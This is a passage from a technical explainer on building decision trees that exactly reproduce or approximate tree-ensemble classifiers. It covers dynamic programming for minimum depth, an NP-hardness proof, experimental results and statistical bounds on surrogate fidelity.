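The recursion starts from uniform regions, whose cells all have the same class. Checking every cell would be slow in a large region, so the algorithm uses its stored results. A region is uniform exactly when both sides of a split are uniform and have the same class. If the stored depth of both sides is 0, the algorithm can therefore determine whether the whole region is uniform by comparing the classes of one cell from each side.

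To save memory, the algorithm stores only the minimum depth for each region, not the tree. It rebuilds the tree at the end, starting from the whole input space. It finds a split whose two sides have stored depths consistent with the region's minimum, then repeats this on each side until it reaches the leaves.

### Solving the running example by hand

With only 18 regions, we can work out every value of Φ. Each row of the table below is a range of x₁ and each column is a range of x₂.

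| Range of x₁ | x₂ at most 6 | x₂ above 6 | All x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| at most 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| above 4, at most 7 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| above 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| at most 7 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| above 4 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| all x₁ | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Six of the zeros are single cells, which are always uniform. Larger regions can be uniform too. For example, the ensemble predicts class 0 wherever x₁ is at most 7 and x₂ is at most 6. With no limit on x₂, the region where x₁ is at most 7 contains three cells of class 0 and one of class 1. One split can't isolate a corner cell, so this region needs depth 2.

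The last entry in the table is the depth for the whole square, which comes from comparing three possible first splits:

- Splitting x₁ at 4 leaves a uniform left side and a right side that needs depth 2, for a total of 3.
- Splitting x₁ at 7 leaves a left side that needs depth 2 and a uniform right side, again for a total of 3.
- Splitting x₂ at 6 leaves two halves that each need depth 1, for a total of 2.

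The shallowest exact tree therefore splits x₂ at 6 first. If x₂ is at most 6, it then splits x₁ at 7, and if x₂ is above 6, it splits x₁ at 4. In both cases the higher values of x₁ belong to class 1. The tree has four leaves:

| x₂ | x₁ | Class |
|---|---|---|
| at most 6 | at most 7 | 0 |
| at most 6 | above 7 | 1 |
| above 6 | at most 4 | 0 |
| above 6 | above 4 | 1 |

No exact tree has fewer than four leaves. Class 0 fills an L-shaped area, covering x₁ at most 4 and the lower part of the strip where x₁ is between 4 and 7. Class 1 fills the rest of the square, which is also L-shaped. Each leaf covers a rectangle, so each class needs at least two leaves. A tree of depth 1 has only two leaves, so the minimum depth is 2.

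The greedy algorithm would not have found this tree because it evaluates only one split at a time. The split on x₂ had the worst Gini index of the three first splits compared earlier, whether the labels were classes or vote shares. It does little to separate the classes by itself, but it leaves two halves that are each easy to finish.

A deeper tree can need fewer tests on average than the shallowest one. A tree that splits x₁ at 4, then x₁ at 7, then x₂ at 6 is exact and also has four leaves, but its depth is 3. On inputs drawn uniformly from the square, it needs an average of 1.9 tests, because 40% of inputs reach a leaf after the first test, while the shallowest tree always needs two. Minimising depth limits the longest path, which may matter less to a doctor than the number of questions a typical patient has to answer.

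The tree also reproduces only the predicted class, not the number of votes for that class. Neighbouring cells in the example always have different numbers of votes for class 1, so a tree that reproduced the vote count could not merge any cells and would need all six leaves. Similarly, if an ensemble predicts a number, such as household income, and nearly every cell has its own predicted value, an exact tree needs nearly as many leaves as there are cells.

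### Searching fewer splits

Solving every region would take too long for most real ensembles, so the algorithm has to skip as many as it can. It can skip regions because a region never needs a deeper tree than a larger region that contains it. Any tree that is exact on the larger region is also exact on the smaller one.

This means that trying a single split of R narrows Φ(R) to two possible values:

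max(Φ(R₁), Φ(R₂)) ≤ Φ(R) ≤ 1 + max(Φ(R₁), Φ(R₂)).

The lower bound holds because R contains both R₁ and R₂, and the upper bound holds because the split gives a tree of that depth. The algorithm keeps the best lower and upper bounds it has found and stops when they meet. In the running example, splitting x₁ at 7 shows that the minimum depth for the whole square is 2 or 3. Splitting x₂ at 6 gives a tree of depth 2, which matches the lower bound, so the algorithm stops.

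The same fact allows binary search over a feature's thresholds. As the threshold increases, the left side of the split grows and the right side shrinks, so the depth needed on the left never decreases and the depth needed on the right never increases.

Suppose a feature has nine thresholds, and splitting at the middle one leaves a left side that needs depth 5 and a right side that needs depth 3. The total depth is 6. Any threshold further to the right would also leave a left side that needs at least depth 5, so it could not give a smaller total depth. The algorithm can discard those four thresholds and continue with the four on the left. If both sides need the same depth, no other threshold for this feature can do better, and the algorithm moves on to the next feature. It has to try at most four of the nine thresholds.

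Binary search doesn't work when the goal is to minimise the number of leaves, because the total is the sum of the leaves on the two sides. If the middle threshold gives 20 leaves on the left and 10 on the right, moving it to the left might change these to 15 and 12, which is better, or to 18 and 15, which is worse. The only way to find out is to try, so the algorithm has to go through the thresholds one by one, although it can still use stored results and bounds.

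It can also drop thresholds before the search begins if crossing them never changes the ensemble's class. This happens when crossing a threshold changes one tree's vote but never changes the majority. None of the three thresholds in the running example can be dropped this way.

Even with these shortcuts, the worst-case running time for minimizing depth is proportional to the number of regions times Σⱼ log hⱼ, and the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of features. Vidal and colleagues found that in practice the algorithm explored far fewer regions than the worst case allows.

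### Why no fast method is likely to work every time

Vidal and colleagues proved that finding the smallest exact tree is NP-hard, by showing that anyone who could do it could also solve 3-SAT. This is the problem of finding out whether a logical formula has a solution, meaning an assignment of true or false to its variables that makes the whole formula true. The formula is a list of clauses that must all hold. Each clause joins three variables or their negations with "or", as in

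(a or b or c) and (not a or not b or d) and (a or not c or not d).

The proof turns a formula with k clauses into an ensemble. Each clause becomes a tree of depth 3 that tests the clause's three variables. Seven of the tree's eight leaves vote True, and the leaf for the one combination that violates the clause votes False. The ensemble also contains k − 1 single-leaf trees that always vote False.

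The ensemble has 2k − 1 trees, so True needs k votes to win. Only the k clause trees can vote True, so True wins only if all of them vote for it. The ensemble therefore predicts True exactly when every clause holds.

The formula above has three clauses, so its ensemble has three clause trees and two constant trees. If a is true and the other variables are false, all three clauses hold and True wins by three votes to two. If all four variables are false, the first clause fails and False wins by three votes to two.

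If the formula has no solution, the ensemble always predicts False, so the smallest exact tree is a single leaf that predicts False. If the formula has a solution, the tree must have at least one leaf that predicts True. We can therefore quickly tell whether the formula has a solution by looking at the tree. This is true whether we minimise depth, leaves or a combination, because a single leaf is the smallest possible tree by any of these measures.

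Translating the formula into trees takes very little time, so a fast algorithm for finding the smallest exact tree would also solve 3-SAT fast, where "fast" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A fast algorithm for 3-SAT would give one for every problem whose solutions are quick to check, which most researchers doubt is possible. NP-hardness does not depend on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger conjecture about the running time of 3-SAT. OpenAI refuted that conjecture in October 2026, as Lance Fortnow explained in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity.

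The same construction shows that even checking whether a tree is exact is hard. A one-leaf tree that always predicts False is exact for an ensemble built from a formula only if the formula has no solution, so checking the tree means solving 3-SAT. Because the tree has only one leaf, the difficulty comes entirely from the ensemble.

A single separating point is enough to refute a false claim of this kind. Here that point is a solution to the formula, and anyone can check it by running it through the trees. No known method gives an equally short proof of every true claim.

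Comparing two single trees is much easier. Vidal and Ferry (2026) note in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* that it takes only polynomial time, because one can check each pair of leaves, one from each tree. The trees disagree only if two overlapping leaves have different classes. If each tree has 100 leaves, there are 10,000 pairs to check. For an ensemble, one would have to check combinations of leaves from all its trees, and ten trees with eight leaves each have about a billion combinations.

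A bank that replaces its forest every year could use this to find every kind of applicant whose classification has changed, by comparing an exact tree for the old forest with one for the new. Building the two trees would still be the hard part.

### How large the exact trees are

NP-hardness concerns the worst case, so a method can still work well on ordinary forests. Vidal and colleagues tested theirs on six data sets, chosen because a forest of ten trees predicted clearly better on them than a single tree grown by CART.

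The data sets had 7 to 17 features and 210 to 17,898 cases. Vidal and colleagues divided each continuous feature into ten ordered levels, which leaves at most nine thresholds per feature, and converted categories into yes-or-no features. They trained ten forests on each data set using ten-fold cross-validation, leaving out a different tenth of the cases each time. Every forest had ten trees with a maximum depth of 3. The table shows averages over the ten forests.

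| Data set | Leaves in the forest | Minimum depth | Leaves when minimising depth | Minimum leaves | Depth when minimising leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 61.1 | 12.5 | 2,279.4 | 890.1 | 18.0 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 46.7 | 8.9 | 119.9 | 37.1 | 8.9 |
| FICO (credit) | 47.3 | 8.6 | 71.3 | 39.2 | 8.6 |
| HTRU2 (pulsars) | 42.6 | 6.0 | 20.2 | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| Pima diabetes | 53.7 | 9.6 | 460.1 | 169.7 | 15.0 |
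| Seeds | 55.7 | 10.2 | 450.9 | 214.6 | 13.8 |

On three of the data sets, the exact tree with the fewest leaves was smaller than the forest. The clearest case was HTRU2, a data set of possible pulsars, where a tree with about 12 leaves reproduced a forest with 43. Someone could read that tree in a few minutes and would then know the forest's prediction for every possible input. The breast cancer forests had 61 leaves across their ten trees, but the smallest exact tree needed 890, which is too many to read. A forest can be compact because the votes of ten small trees combine in many ways, while a single tree has to represent each combination that affects the prediction.

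Stacking ten trees of depth 3 produces an exact tree of depth at most 30, but the minimum depth averaged 9.3 over the six data sets. An exact tree can therefore make predictions faster than the forest, which has to run each input through all ten trees.

Minimising depth alone produced trees with far more leaves than necessary, an average of 567 compared with a minimum of 227. The depth objective depends only on the longest path, so it doesn't penalise extra leaves elsewhere in the tree. Minimising leaves alone made the diabetes trees more than 50% deeper. The combined objective was a good compromise, keeping the minimum depth with an average of 266 leaves.

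It may be possible to do slightly better than 266. For each region, the algorithm for the combined objective stores only a tree of minimum depth. When one side of a split needs a deeper tree than the other, the shallower side could use a deeper tree with fewer leaves without increasing the overall depth, but the algorithm never considers it.

The exact trees also vary widely in size around these averages, even when the forests were trained on nearly the same data. Any two of the ten training sets for a given data set share about 89% of their cases. The FICO forests each had between 40 and 52 leaves, but their smallest exact trees had between 4 and 107. For breast cancer, the smallest exact trees had between 321 and 1,717 leaves. An analyst can't tell from the size of a forest whether its exact tree will be readable, and retraining the forest may replace a readable tree with an unreadable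 one.

By definition, the exact trees had the same test accuracy as the forests, an average of 80.4%. Many of the exact trees' leaves cover combinations of features that no training case has. Vidal and colleagues also tried removing splits with no training data on one side, which makes the trees smaller, but they are then no longer guaranteed to match the forests exactly.

### Running time

Finding the shallowest tree took less than a second on average for five of the six data sets, and 39 seconds for breast cancer. Finding the tree with the fewest leaves took longer because binary search could not be used. For breast cancer, it took an average of 23 minutes.

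Vidal and colleagues measured the running time on smaller samples of the FICO data, varying one quantity at a time from a baseline of 2,500 cases, ten features and ten trees. The time grew exponentially with the number of features, as expected from the formula for regions. Varying the number of trees from 3 to 20 had much less effect.

More training data made the algorithm faster. With more cases, the trees in a forest tend to split in the same places, so the forest has fewer distinct thresholds and the algorithm has fewer regions to consider. This may explain why the algorithm took only 0.05 seconds on the full FICO data set, which has the most features of the six. The three data sets with fewer than 800 cases were the slowest and had the largest exact trees, while the three with more than 6,900 cases were fast and had small ones. Six data sets are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern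 suggests that forests trained on little data are harder to replace with a readable tree.

The forests in the timing experiments were small by ordinary standards. The largest had 20 trees, while Liu and colleagues' income model had 500 trees of depth 6. Dividing the features into ten levels also made the computation easier, since a forest trained on the raw values could have had many more thresholds. A tree that exactly reproduces the simplified forest does not necessarily reproduce one trained on the original data. The experiments show that exact replacement is practical for small forests with coarse features, but they provide little evidence about ensembles with hundreds of deep trees.

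### Exact trees that are not the smallest

Vidal and colleagues also developed a faster method that still guarantees an exact tree but no longer guarantees the smallest one. It starts with the whole input space and treats each region as follows:

1. It picks 1,000 cells in the region at random and finds the ensemble's class for each.
2. If the classes differ, it chooses the split that best separates them, using information gain, a measure of purity similar to the Gini index. It then repeats the process on each side.
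3. If all 1,000 cells have the same class, it uses an integer-programming solver to find out whether any other cell in the region has a different one. If there is none, the region becomes a leaf. If the solver finds one, the method keeps splitting.

The solver systematically searches a region for a cell with a different class, and if it finishes without finding one, it has proved that the region is uniform. If one cell in a region of a million has a different class, a random sample of 1,000 cells will miss it 99.9% of the time, so without the solver the result would be only an approximate surrogate.

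An integer program is an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. These variables can represent the leaf that an input reaches in each tree, with constraints to ensure that a single input could reach all those leaves. Proving that a region is uniform is NP-hard, for the same reason that checking a tree with one leaf is, but solvers can often do it quickly. According to Vidal and Ferry, the best integer-programming solvers have become between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s because of better algorithms and hardware.

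The table compares the running times of the three methods and shows how much larger the faster method's trees are. Extra depth is measured against the shallowest tree, and extra leaves against the tree with the fewest leaves.

| Data set | Minimum depth (seconds) | Minimum leaves (seconds) | Faster method (seconds) | Extra depth | Extra leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 39.09 | 1,381.45 | 1.14 | 44.8% | 48.4% |
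| COMPAS | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0% | 4.9% |
| FICO | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.03 | 0% | 1.8% |
| HTRU2 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 8.3% | 10.9% |
| Pima diabetes | 0.91 | 17.95 | 0.19 | 44.8% | 25.6% |
| Seeds | 0.37 | 5.96 | 0.24 | 37.3% | 29.0% |
| Average | 6.74 | 234.28 | 0.28 | 22.5% | 20.1% |

On average, the faster method's trees were 22.5% deeper and had 20.1% more leaves than the minimum. The increase was small where the exact trees were already small, as with COMPAS and FICO. It was largest for breast cancer, where the time fell from 23 minutes to about a second but the tree, already too long to read, grew by almost half. The faster method therefore adds little to the trees that someone could realistically read.

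The method also took less than a minute on three larger data sets, including Miniboone, which has more than 130,000 cases and 50 features. But a tree computed quickly can still be too large to read, because the ensemble limits how small an exact tree can be.

A tree can fall below that minimum if it only has to match the ensemble on part of the input space. Vidal and Ferry point out that the recursion can start from such a region. A bank, for example, could ask for a tree that is exact for loans below a certain amount. The result is never deeper than the shallowest tree for the whole space, and it can be much simpler. In the running example, a tree with one split matches the ensemble wherever x₂ is at most 6.

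## Measuring how closely the surrogate agrees

An exact tree needs no fidelity score, but an analyst who wants a shorter tree has to accept some disagreement with the ensemble. Several measures quantify that disagreement, and they can rank the same surrogates differently. With properly chosen test inputs, the analyst can also bound how often the surrogate and the ensemble disagree on new inputs.

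### Agreement on classes

The simplest measure of fidelity is the share of inputs to which the surrogate T and the original model F give the same class. It means little when the original model gives nearly every input the same class. If a lender's model approves 91% of applicants, a single-leaf surrogate that approves everyone has 91% fidelity but contains no information about who gets refused. *DeforestVis* (2023), which presents a tool for explaining models with one-split trees, warns that overall measures may be inadequate when classes are imbalanced or when some errors cost more than others.

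Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would arise by chance. Let pₒ be the observed agreement. Let pₑ be the agreement we would expect if the surrogate handed out its classes at random, in the same proportions as before. To get pₑ, multiply the two models' shares of each class and add up the products. Then

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

Perfect agreement gives κ = 1. For the surrogate that approves everyone, pₑ = 0.91 × 1 + 0.09 × 0 = 0.91, which equals pₒ, so κ = 0. In the running example, the tree that splits only at x₁ = 7 agrees with the ensemble on 88% of the square, and its kappa is 0.74.

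Kappa depends on how common the classes are, so it is a poor way to compare surrogates of different models. If two models each approve half of all applicants and agree on 95% of them, κ is 0.90. With the lender's 91% approval rate, the same 95% agreement can give a κ of 0.59 or 0.76, depending on where the disagreements fall. Measuring agreement separately for each of the original model's classes shows the difference:

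| Surrogate | Overall agreement | Kappa | Agreement on approvals | Agreement on refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everyone | 91% | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| Finds 4 of every 9 refusals | 95% | 0.59 | 100% | 44% |
| Finds all refusals, adds 5 per 100 applicants | 95% | 0.76 | 95% | 100% |

Someone who has only the surrogate needs the reverse figure, which is how often the original model also refuses an applicant when the tree does. For the surrogate in the last row, this is 9 times out of 14, or 64%. The F₁ score that Bastani and colleagues used combines both directions for one class, so it can't show which of them is weak. With more than two classes, a single score can hide more. *LIMEtree* (2020), which describes a method for explaining several classes with one surrogate tree, reports the fit separately for each of the three classes that the original model rates highest.

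### First choices and top-three choices

When there are many classes, measured agreement can depend more on what counts as a match than on the surrogate. In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) trained a neural network to keep a simulated electricity grid with 14 substations running. The network relieves overloaded lines by changing how equipment connects at a substation. It ranks 219 possible actions, and they distilled it into a decision tree with 100 leaves. The tree picked the network's top-ranked action in 78.3% of test states and one of the network's top three in 99.9%.

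An operator who wants to know what the network would do needs the lower figure, since the tree chooses a different action in more than one state in five. The higher figure shows that the tree almost never picks an action the network ranks low. But an action can rank high and still have a low probability. The network might give its first choice a probability of 90% and its third 1%.

Neither figure means much without a baseline. One leaf of the tree holds 89.6% of the samples and always picks the same action. If the test states are spread over the leaves in the same way, the other 99 leaves account for at most 10.4 of the 78.3 percentage points of first-choice agreement. A surrogate with no splits, which always picked that action, would therefore match the network's first choice in at least 67.9% of states and its top three in at least 89.5%.

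### Agreement on scores and probabilities

Many ensembles produce a number, such as a price or a probability. The usual measure of fidelity is then R², computed against the original model's predictions instead of the true values:

R² = 1 − Σ (F(x⁽ⁱ⁾) − T(x⁽ⁱ⁾))² / Σ (F(x⁽ⁱ⁾) − F̄)²,

where F̄ is the original model's average prediction. An R² of 1 means perfect agreement, and a surrogate that always predicts F̄ scores 0. Herbinger and colleagues found in simulations that R² rose with the number of leaves for every type of surrogate they tried, so comparing two surrogates by R² is fair only if they are about the same size.

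R² measures errors relative to how much the original model's predictions vary. Suppose a surrogate's probabilities are off by 5 percentage points on every input. R² is 0.96 if the original model's probabilities have a standard deviation of 25 points, but 0.31 if the standard deviation is 6 points. The mean absolute difference, (1/n) Σ |F(x⁽ⁱ⁾) − T(x⁽ⁱ⁾)|, is 5 points in both cases.

Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, report both measures for 32 models that predict outcomes for stroke patients. OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra wrote one set of surrogates after querying the models, and an analyst fitted another set. The outputs were log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the predicted risk. For the eight logistic regression models, the average R² was nearly the same for the language model's surrogates (0.995) and the analyst's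 (0.988), but the mean absolute difference was 0.010 for the language model's and 0.077 for the analyst's. For a patient with a risk near 50%, those differences correspond to errors of 0.25 and about 2 percentage points.

A surrogate with a high R² can also make large errors in a small group. Liu and Yang had planted flaws in six of those eight models. In two of the six, the flaw lowered the log-odds by 1 for patients who met a combination of conditions, which reduces a risk of 50% to 27%. Such groups made up 6% to 13% of the training patients. The analyst's surrogate had only two terms for combinations of features, both fixed in advance, so it was poorly suited to reproducing such a flaw. Its R² was still at least 0.968 for all eight models.

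The mean absolute difference has the same weakness. An average gap of 1 point could mean 1 point on every input, or 50 points on 2% of them and none on the rest. *EXPLAINREDUCE* (Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki, 2025) adds coverage, the share of inputs on which the error stays within a chosen tolerance. On the Adult data set, which concerns people's incomes, a single linear model had a lower average error on test data than a large collection of local explanations (simple models that each imitate the original near one input). But its error was within the tolerance on only about 60% of the inputs, a smaller share than the collection achieved.

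Some measures divide each error by the size of the prediction. *Evaluating Explainability in Machine Learning Predictions through Explainer-Agnostic Metrics* (2023) defines fidelity for numerical predictions as 1 minus the average of |F − T| / max(|F|, |T|), where F and T are the two models' predictions. Predictions of 100 and 101 score 0.99, while predictions of 0.01 and 0.02 score 0.5. This makes sense if doubling a small risk is a serious error. If only the absolute gap matters, the score gives too much weight to inputs where both predictions are close to zero.

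For class probabilities, Seppäläinen and colleagues use the squared Hellinger distance. If the original model gives class k the probability pₖ and the surrogate gives it qₖ, the distance on that input is

H² = ½ Σₖ (√pₖ − √qₖ)².

This distance runs from 0, when the two models give identical probabilities, to 1, when no class has a nonzero probability under both. A lower average over the inputs means closer agreement, so readers need to check whether a higher or lower "fidelity" score is better. They chose this distance because it is numerically more stable than the better-known Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ pₖ ln(pₖ/qₖ), which becomes infinite if the surrogate gives zero probability to a class that has a nonzero probability under the original model. This can easily happen with a surrogate tree grown on class labels, since any leaf with only one class in its training data assigns zero probability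 to the others.

Distance between probabilities and agreement on classes can rank two surrogates in opposite orders. Suppose the original model gives class 1 a probability of 51%. A surrogate that gives it 49% picks the other class, but H² is only 0.0002. A surrogate that gives it 99% picks the same class, but H² is 0.22. The second surrogate is better if the lender acts only on the class, but the first is much better if the probability sets the interest rate, because it is off by 2 percentage points rather than 48.

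### Fidelity is not accuracy

None of these measures uses the true outcomes. The table below illustrates the consequence with an invented two-class test set of 100 cases, 80 of which the original model classifies correctly.

| Model | Matches the original where it is right (80 cases) | Matches the original where it is wrong (20 cases) | Fidelity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 80 | 20 | 100% | 80% |
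| Surrogate A | 77 | 19 | 96% | 78% |
| Surrogate B | 77 | 9 | 86% | 88% |

Surrogate B is more accurate than the original model because it corrects 11 of the original's 20 errors, but each correction lowers B's fidelity. A bank looking for a replacement should prefer B, while an auditor investigating the original model should prefer A, because B omits more than half of the mistakes the auditor wants to find.

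Fidelity limits how far apart the two models' accuracies can be. The accuracies can differ only because of inputs on which the models disagree, so a surrogate with 96% fidelity has an accuracy within 4 percentage points of the original model's on the same inputs. But equal accuracy guarantees little about fidelity, since the two models can be wrong on different inputs.

The power-grid tree is a real case like surrogate B. In 100 simulated episodes of up to three weeks, it kept the grid running to the end 59 times and earned an average reward of 5,584, compared with 37 times and 4,530 for the network it imitated. Dmitruka and Freivalds also distilled the network into a random forest, which matched the network's first choice in only 63.3% of test states but earned almost the same reward as the tree, 5,581. They suggest that the network was only partly trained and sometimes chose a poor action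 at random, whereas the tree and the forest always make the same choice in the same state. The tree would be a good controller, but its success doesn't show that it describes the network, and it relied on different input variables from the network.

A surrogate can also have high fidelity and poor accuracy when the output is a number. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained a neural network to predict medical insurance costs and then fitted a linear surrogate to its predictions. The surrogate had an R² of 0.92 against the network's predictions but only 0.67 against the true costs. Against the true costs, the network had an R² of 0.87, and an ordinary linear model trained on those costs had 0.78. Both the surrogate and the ordinary model are linear, so the surrogate did worse because it was fitted to the network's predictions instead of the true costs.

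### What agreement on a test set proves

All these scores measure agreement on the inputs in the sample. *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (Ozaki, Confalonieri and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes such a score from probabilistic fidelity, the probability that the two models agree on a new input from a given distribution. A test set can be used to bound this probability, but not to determine it exactly.

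Suppose the models disagree on a share p of all inputs, and the analyst draws n test inputs independently. The chance of seeing no disagreement is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were large, a clean result would be very unlikely, so a clean result is evidence against large values of p. To get a limit with 95% confidence, find the value of p at which a clean result would have a probability of exactly 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

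The limit is 0.3% for 1,000 test inputs and close to 3/n for n inputs, so ruling out a disagreement rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 inputs. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derived the same limit for small medical trials in which no patient suffers a side effect. They warn against concluding from such a trial that the treatment is harmless, and the same caution applies to a surrogate that agrees with the original model on all 30 of its test cases.

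If the test set contains k disagreements, the limit is the largest p for which k or fewer would still have a probability of at least 5%:

Σⱼ₌₀ᵏ C(n, j) pʲ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ ≥ 0.05,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j inputs from n. A computer finds this value at once.

| Test inputs | Upper limit, no disagreement | Upper limit, one disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 39% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 15% |
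| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.47% |

A two-sided 95% interval allows a 2.5% chance of error on each side. With 5 disagreements in 1,000 inputs, the interval for the disagreement rate runs from 0.16% to 1.16%.

Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, recommends this exact calculation for reporting a classifier's error rate, and it works equally well for disagreement between two models. Many people instead use the normal approximation, which puts the interval at k/n plus or minus about two standard errors. When the test finds no disagreement, that interval has zero width, wrongly implying that the surrogate is proven perfect. Another shortcut, k/n + √(ln(1/0.05)/(2n)), is always safe but can be very loose. For 1,000 inputs without disagreement, it gives 3.9%, thirteen times the exact limit. Both shortcuts are at their worst when disagreement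 is rare, as it is for good surrogates.

### Thinly tested leaves

A reader of a surrogate tree usually looks at the one path that applies to a particular applicant or patient, so they need to know the fidelity of the leaf at the end of that path. *REASONX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026) defines this as the estimated probability that the original model gives the leaf's class to inputs that reach the leaf. In the running example, the tree that splits at x₁ = 7 has an overall fidelity of 88%, but its fidelity is 100% at the leaf where x₁ is above 7 and 83% at another leaf.

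Each leaf receives only part of the test set, so the limits for single leaves are much weaker than the overall limit. Suppose a tree with four leaves agrees with the original model on all 1,000 test inputs, and the overall limit is 0.3%:

| Test inputs at the leaf | Upper limit for this leaf alone | Upper limit, all four leaves together |
|---|---|---|
| 700 | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| 260 | 1.1% | 1.7% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 14% |
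| 10 | 26% | 35% |

The surrogate and the ensemble can agree closely overall and still disagree often at the surrogate's smallest leaf. If 1% of inputs reach that leaf and the models disagree on 30% of them, the leaf adds only 0.3 percentage points to the overall disagreement rate.

The last column gives limits meant to hold for all four leaves at once. Each separate limit has a 5% chance of failing, and these chances can add up. Dividing the 5% by the number of leaves keeps the chance that any limit fails at 5% or less, so each leaf's limit becomes 1 − 0.0125^(1/n). This increases the limits only moderately, even for large trees, because they grow with the logarithm of the number of leaves.

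In the power grid tree, 99 leaves share about 10% of the samples. If 1,000 test states were spread the same way, each of these leaves would receive about one. A single agreeing state gives an upper limit of 95% on a leaf's disagreement rate, which is almost no information. Nearly all of the tree's rules may therefore be barely tested, even if its most common recommendation is well tested.

If the surrogate and the original model agree on all of 59 randomly sampled inputs that reach a leaf, an analyst can be 95% confident that they disagree on less than 5% of the inputs reaching it. If one applicant in a thousand reaches the leaf, the analyst needs about 59,000 applicants to get that sample. A bank may already have that many, since it can run old applications through both models even if it doesn't know who repaid.

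Engineers already calculate limits of this kind for a related purpose. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs, 2022) describes trees that group situations by how often another model, such as a camera system that detects pedestrians, makes mistakes. Each leaf has an upper limit on the error rate at a chosen confidence level. The trees measure errors against the truth rather than disagreement with another model, but the arithmetic is the same. The data used to calculate the limits must be representative of the situations the system will meet, and must not have been used to train the tree.

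### When the limits hold

Limits on disagreement between a surrogate and its original model are valid only if the test inputs are independent draws from the distribution of inputs the models will receive in use. The test inputs must also have played no part in building or choosing the surrogate.

A test on synthetic inputs puts a bound on disagreement only for synthetic inputs, not for real applicants, and a test on last year's applicants may not cover next year's. In the power-grid study, the tree was trained only on states in which at least one line was loaded above 85% of its limit. If the test states came from the same collection, the 78.3% figure applies only to a grid under stress.

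Test inputs that come in groups are not independent. The grid simulation advances in steps of five minutes, so consecutive states are nearly identical, and a thousand of them contain far less information than a thousand states from separate episodes. If n results come in groups of m, with a correlation of ρ within groups, the effective sample size is n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ). Liu and Yang made this correction when GPT-6 Astra audited each of 24 flawed models three times and found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. The three runs on each model always agreed, so ρ was 1 and the 72 runs counted as only 24. The 95% interval for the success rate was therefore 80% to 99%, rather than the 88% to 99% they would have got by treating the runs as independent.

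The other condition is easier to violate without noticing, because analysts often use fidelity to choose the surrogate. *BELLATREX* (2022) presents a method for explaining a forest's prediction on one input at a time. The method picks the settings that give the highest fidelity on that input, so it needs no separate validation data. This is harmless as long as the score describes only that input, but the score would overestimate fidelity on other inputs.

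An analyst can adjust the upper limit on the disagreement rate to account for choosing among several trees. Suppose the analyst grows 100 candidate trees, as Zhou and colleagues did to find a reproducible one, and keeps a tree that agrees with the original model on all 1,000 test inputs. Dividing the 5% error probability by 100 raises the limit from 0.3% to 0.76%. The adjustment is valid only if the analyst fixed the list of candidates before looking at the test results.

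If the inputs used to measure agreement were also used to grow the tree, the guarantee has to cover every tree the algorithm could have produced, which takes many more inputs. Ozaki and colleagues calculated how many for trees that imitate language models choosing between "he" and "she" in short sentences about people's jobs. They wanted 90% confidence that the tree and the model would disagree on at most 20% of sentences. A tree that fits its training sentences perfectly needs 124 of them if it has three splits and 257 if it has ten. With fresh test sentences, 11 would be enough for either tree, provided the tree and the model agreed on all of them. Their template produces only 360 different sentences, so it would also have been practical to test them all, with no need for a statistical estimate.

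### What to report

A reader can judge a claim of high fidelity if the report on the surrogate gives:

- the surrogate's depth and number of leaves
- where the test inputs came from, how many there were, whether they came in groups, and whether any of them helped to build or choose the surrogate
- the formula for the measure, and the score of a surrogate with no splits
- agreement for each class or, for numerical outputs, the mean absolute difference and the largest gaps
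- the number of disagreements, with an upper limit on the disagreement rate
- the same counts and limits for every leaf
- the accuracy of both models on the same inputs, if the true outcomes are known

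## What goes wrong where data are sparse

Full agreement on 1,000 test inputs is good evidence that a surrogate rarely disagrees with its original model on inputs from the same source, but it is no evidence about inputs that the source never produces. This matters for tree ensembles because they make detailed predictions even in regions where they had no training data. A surrogate that reproduces those predictions can become far too large to read. If it leaves them out, it can disagree with the ensemble in those regions, and tests on inputs from the same source will not detect the disagreement.

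### Predictions without data

A decision tree chooses each threshold from the training cases at one node, then applies it to every input that reaches that node. A lender's tree might learn an income threshold of 40,000 from applicants aged 25 to 60 but apply it to an applicant aged 90. An ensemble combines thresholds from many trees, which divide the input space into cells, including some with no training cases. Ten features with nine thresholds each produce ten billion cells, so a million training cases can occupy at most 0.01% of them.

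The position of a threshold can also be arbitrary. *Stochastic Threshold Model Trees* (2020) explains that ordinary forests consider only thresholds halfway between neighboring training values. If the training data include applicants earning 60,000 and 100,000 but none in between, a split in that gap goes at 80,000, although 65,000 would fit the data equally well. Many trees can share the same midpoint, so averaging them still leaves an abrupt step. Beyond the last training value, the forest repeats its prediction for the nearest training cases.

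To see how votes combine without data, suppose the ensemble in the running example had 1,000 training points, and that x₁ and x₂ usually rise together:

| x₁ | x₂ | Training points | Votes of A, B, C | Ensemble's class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| at most 4 | at most 6 | 490 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| at most 4 | above 6 | 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 0 |
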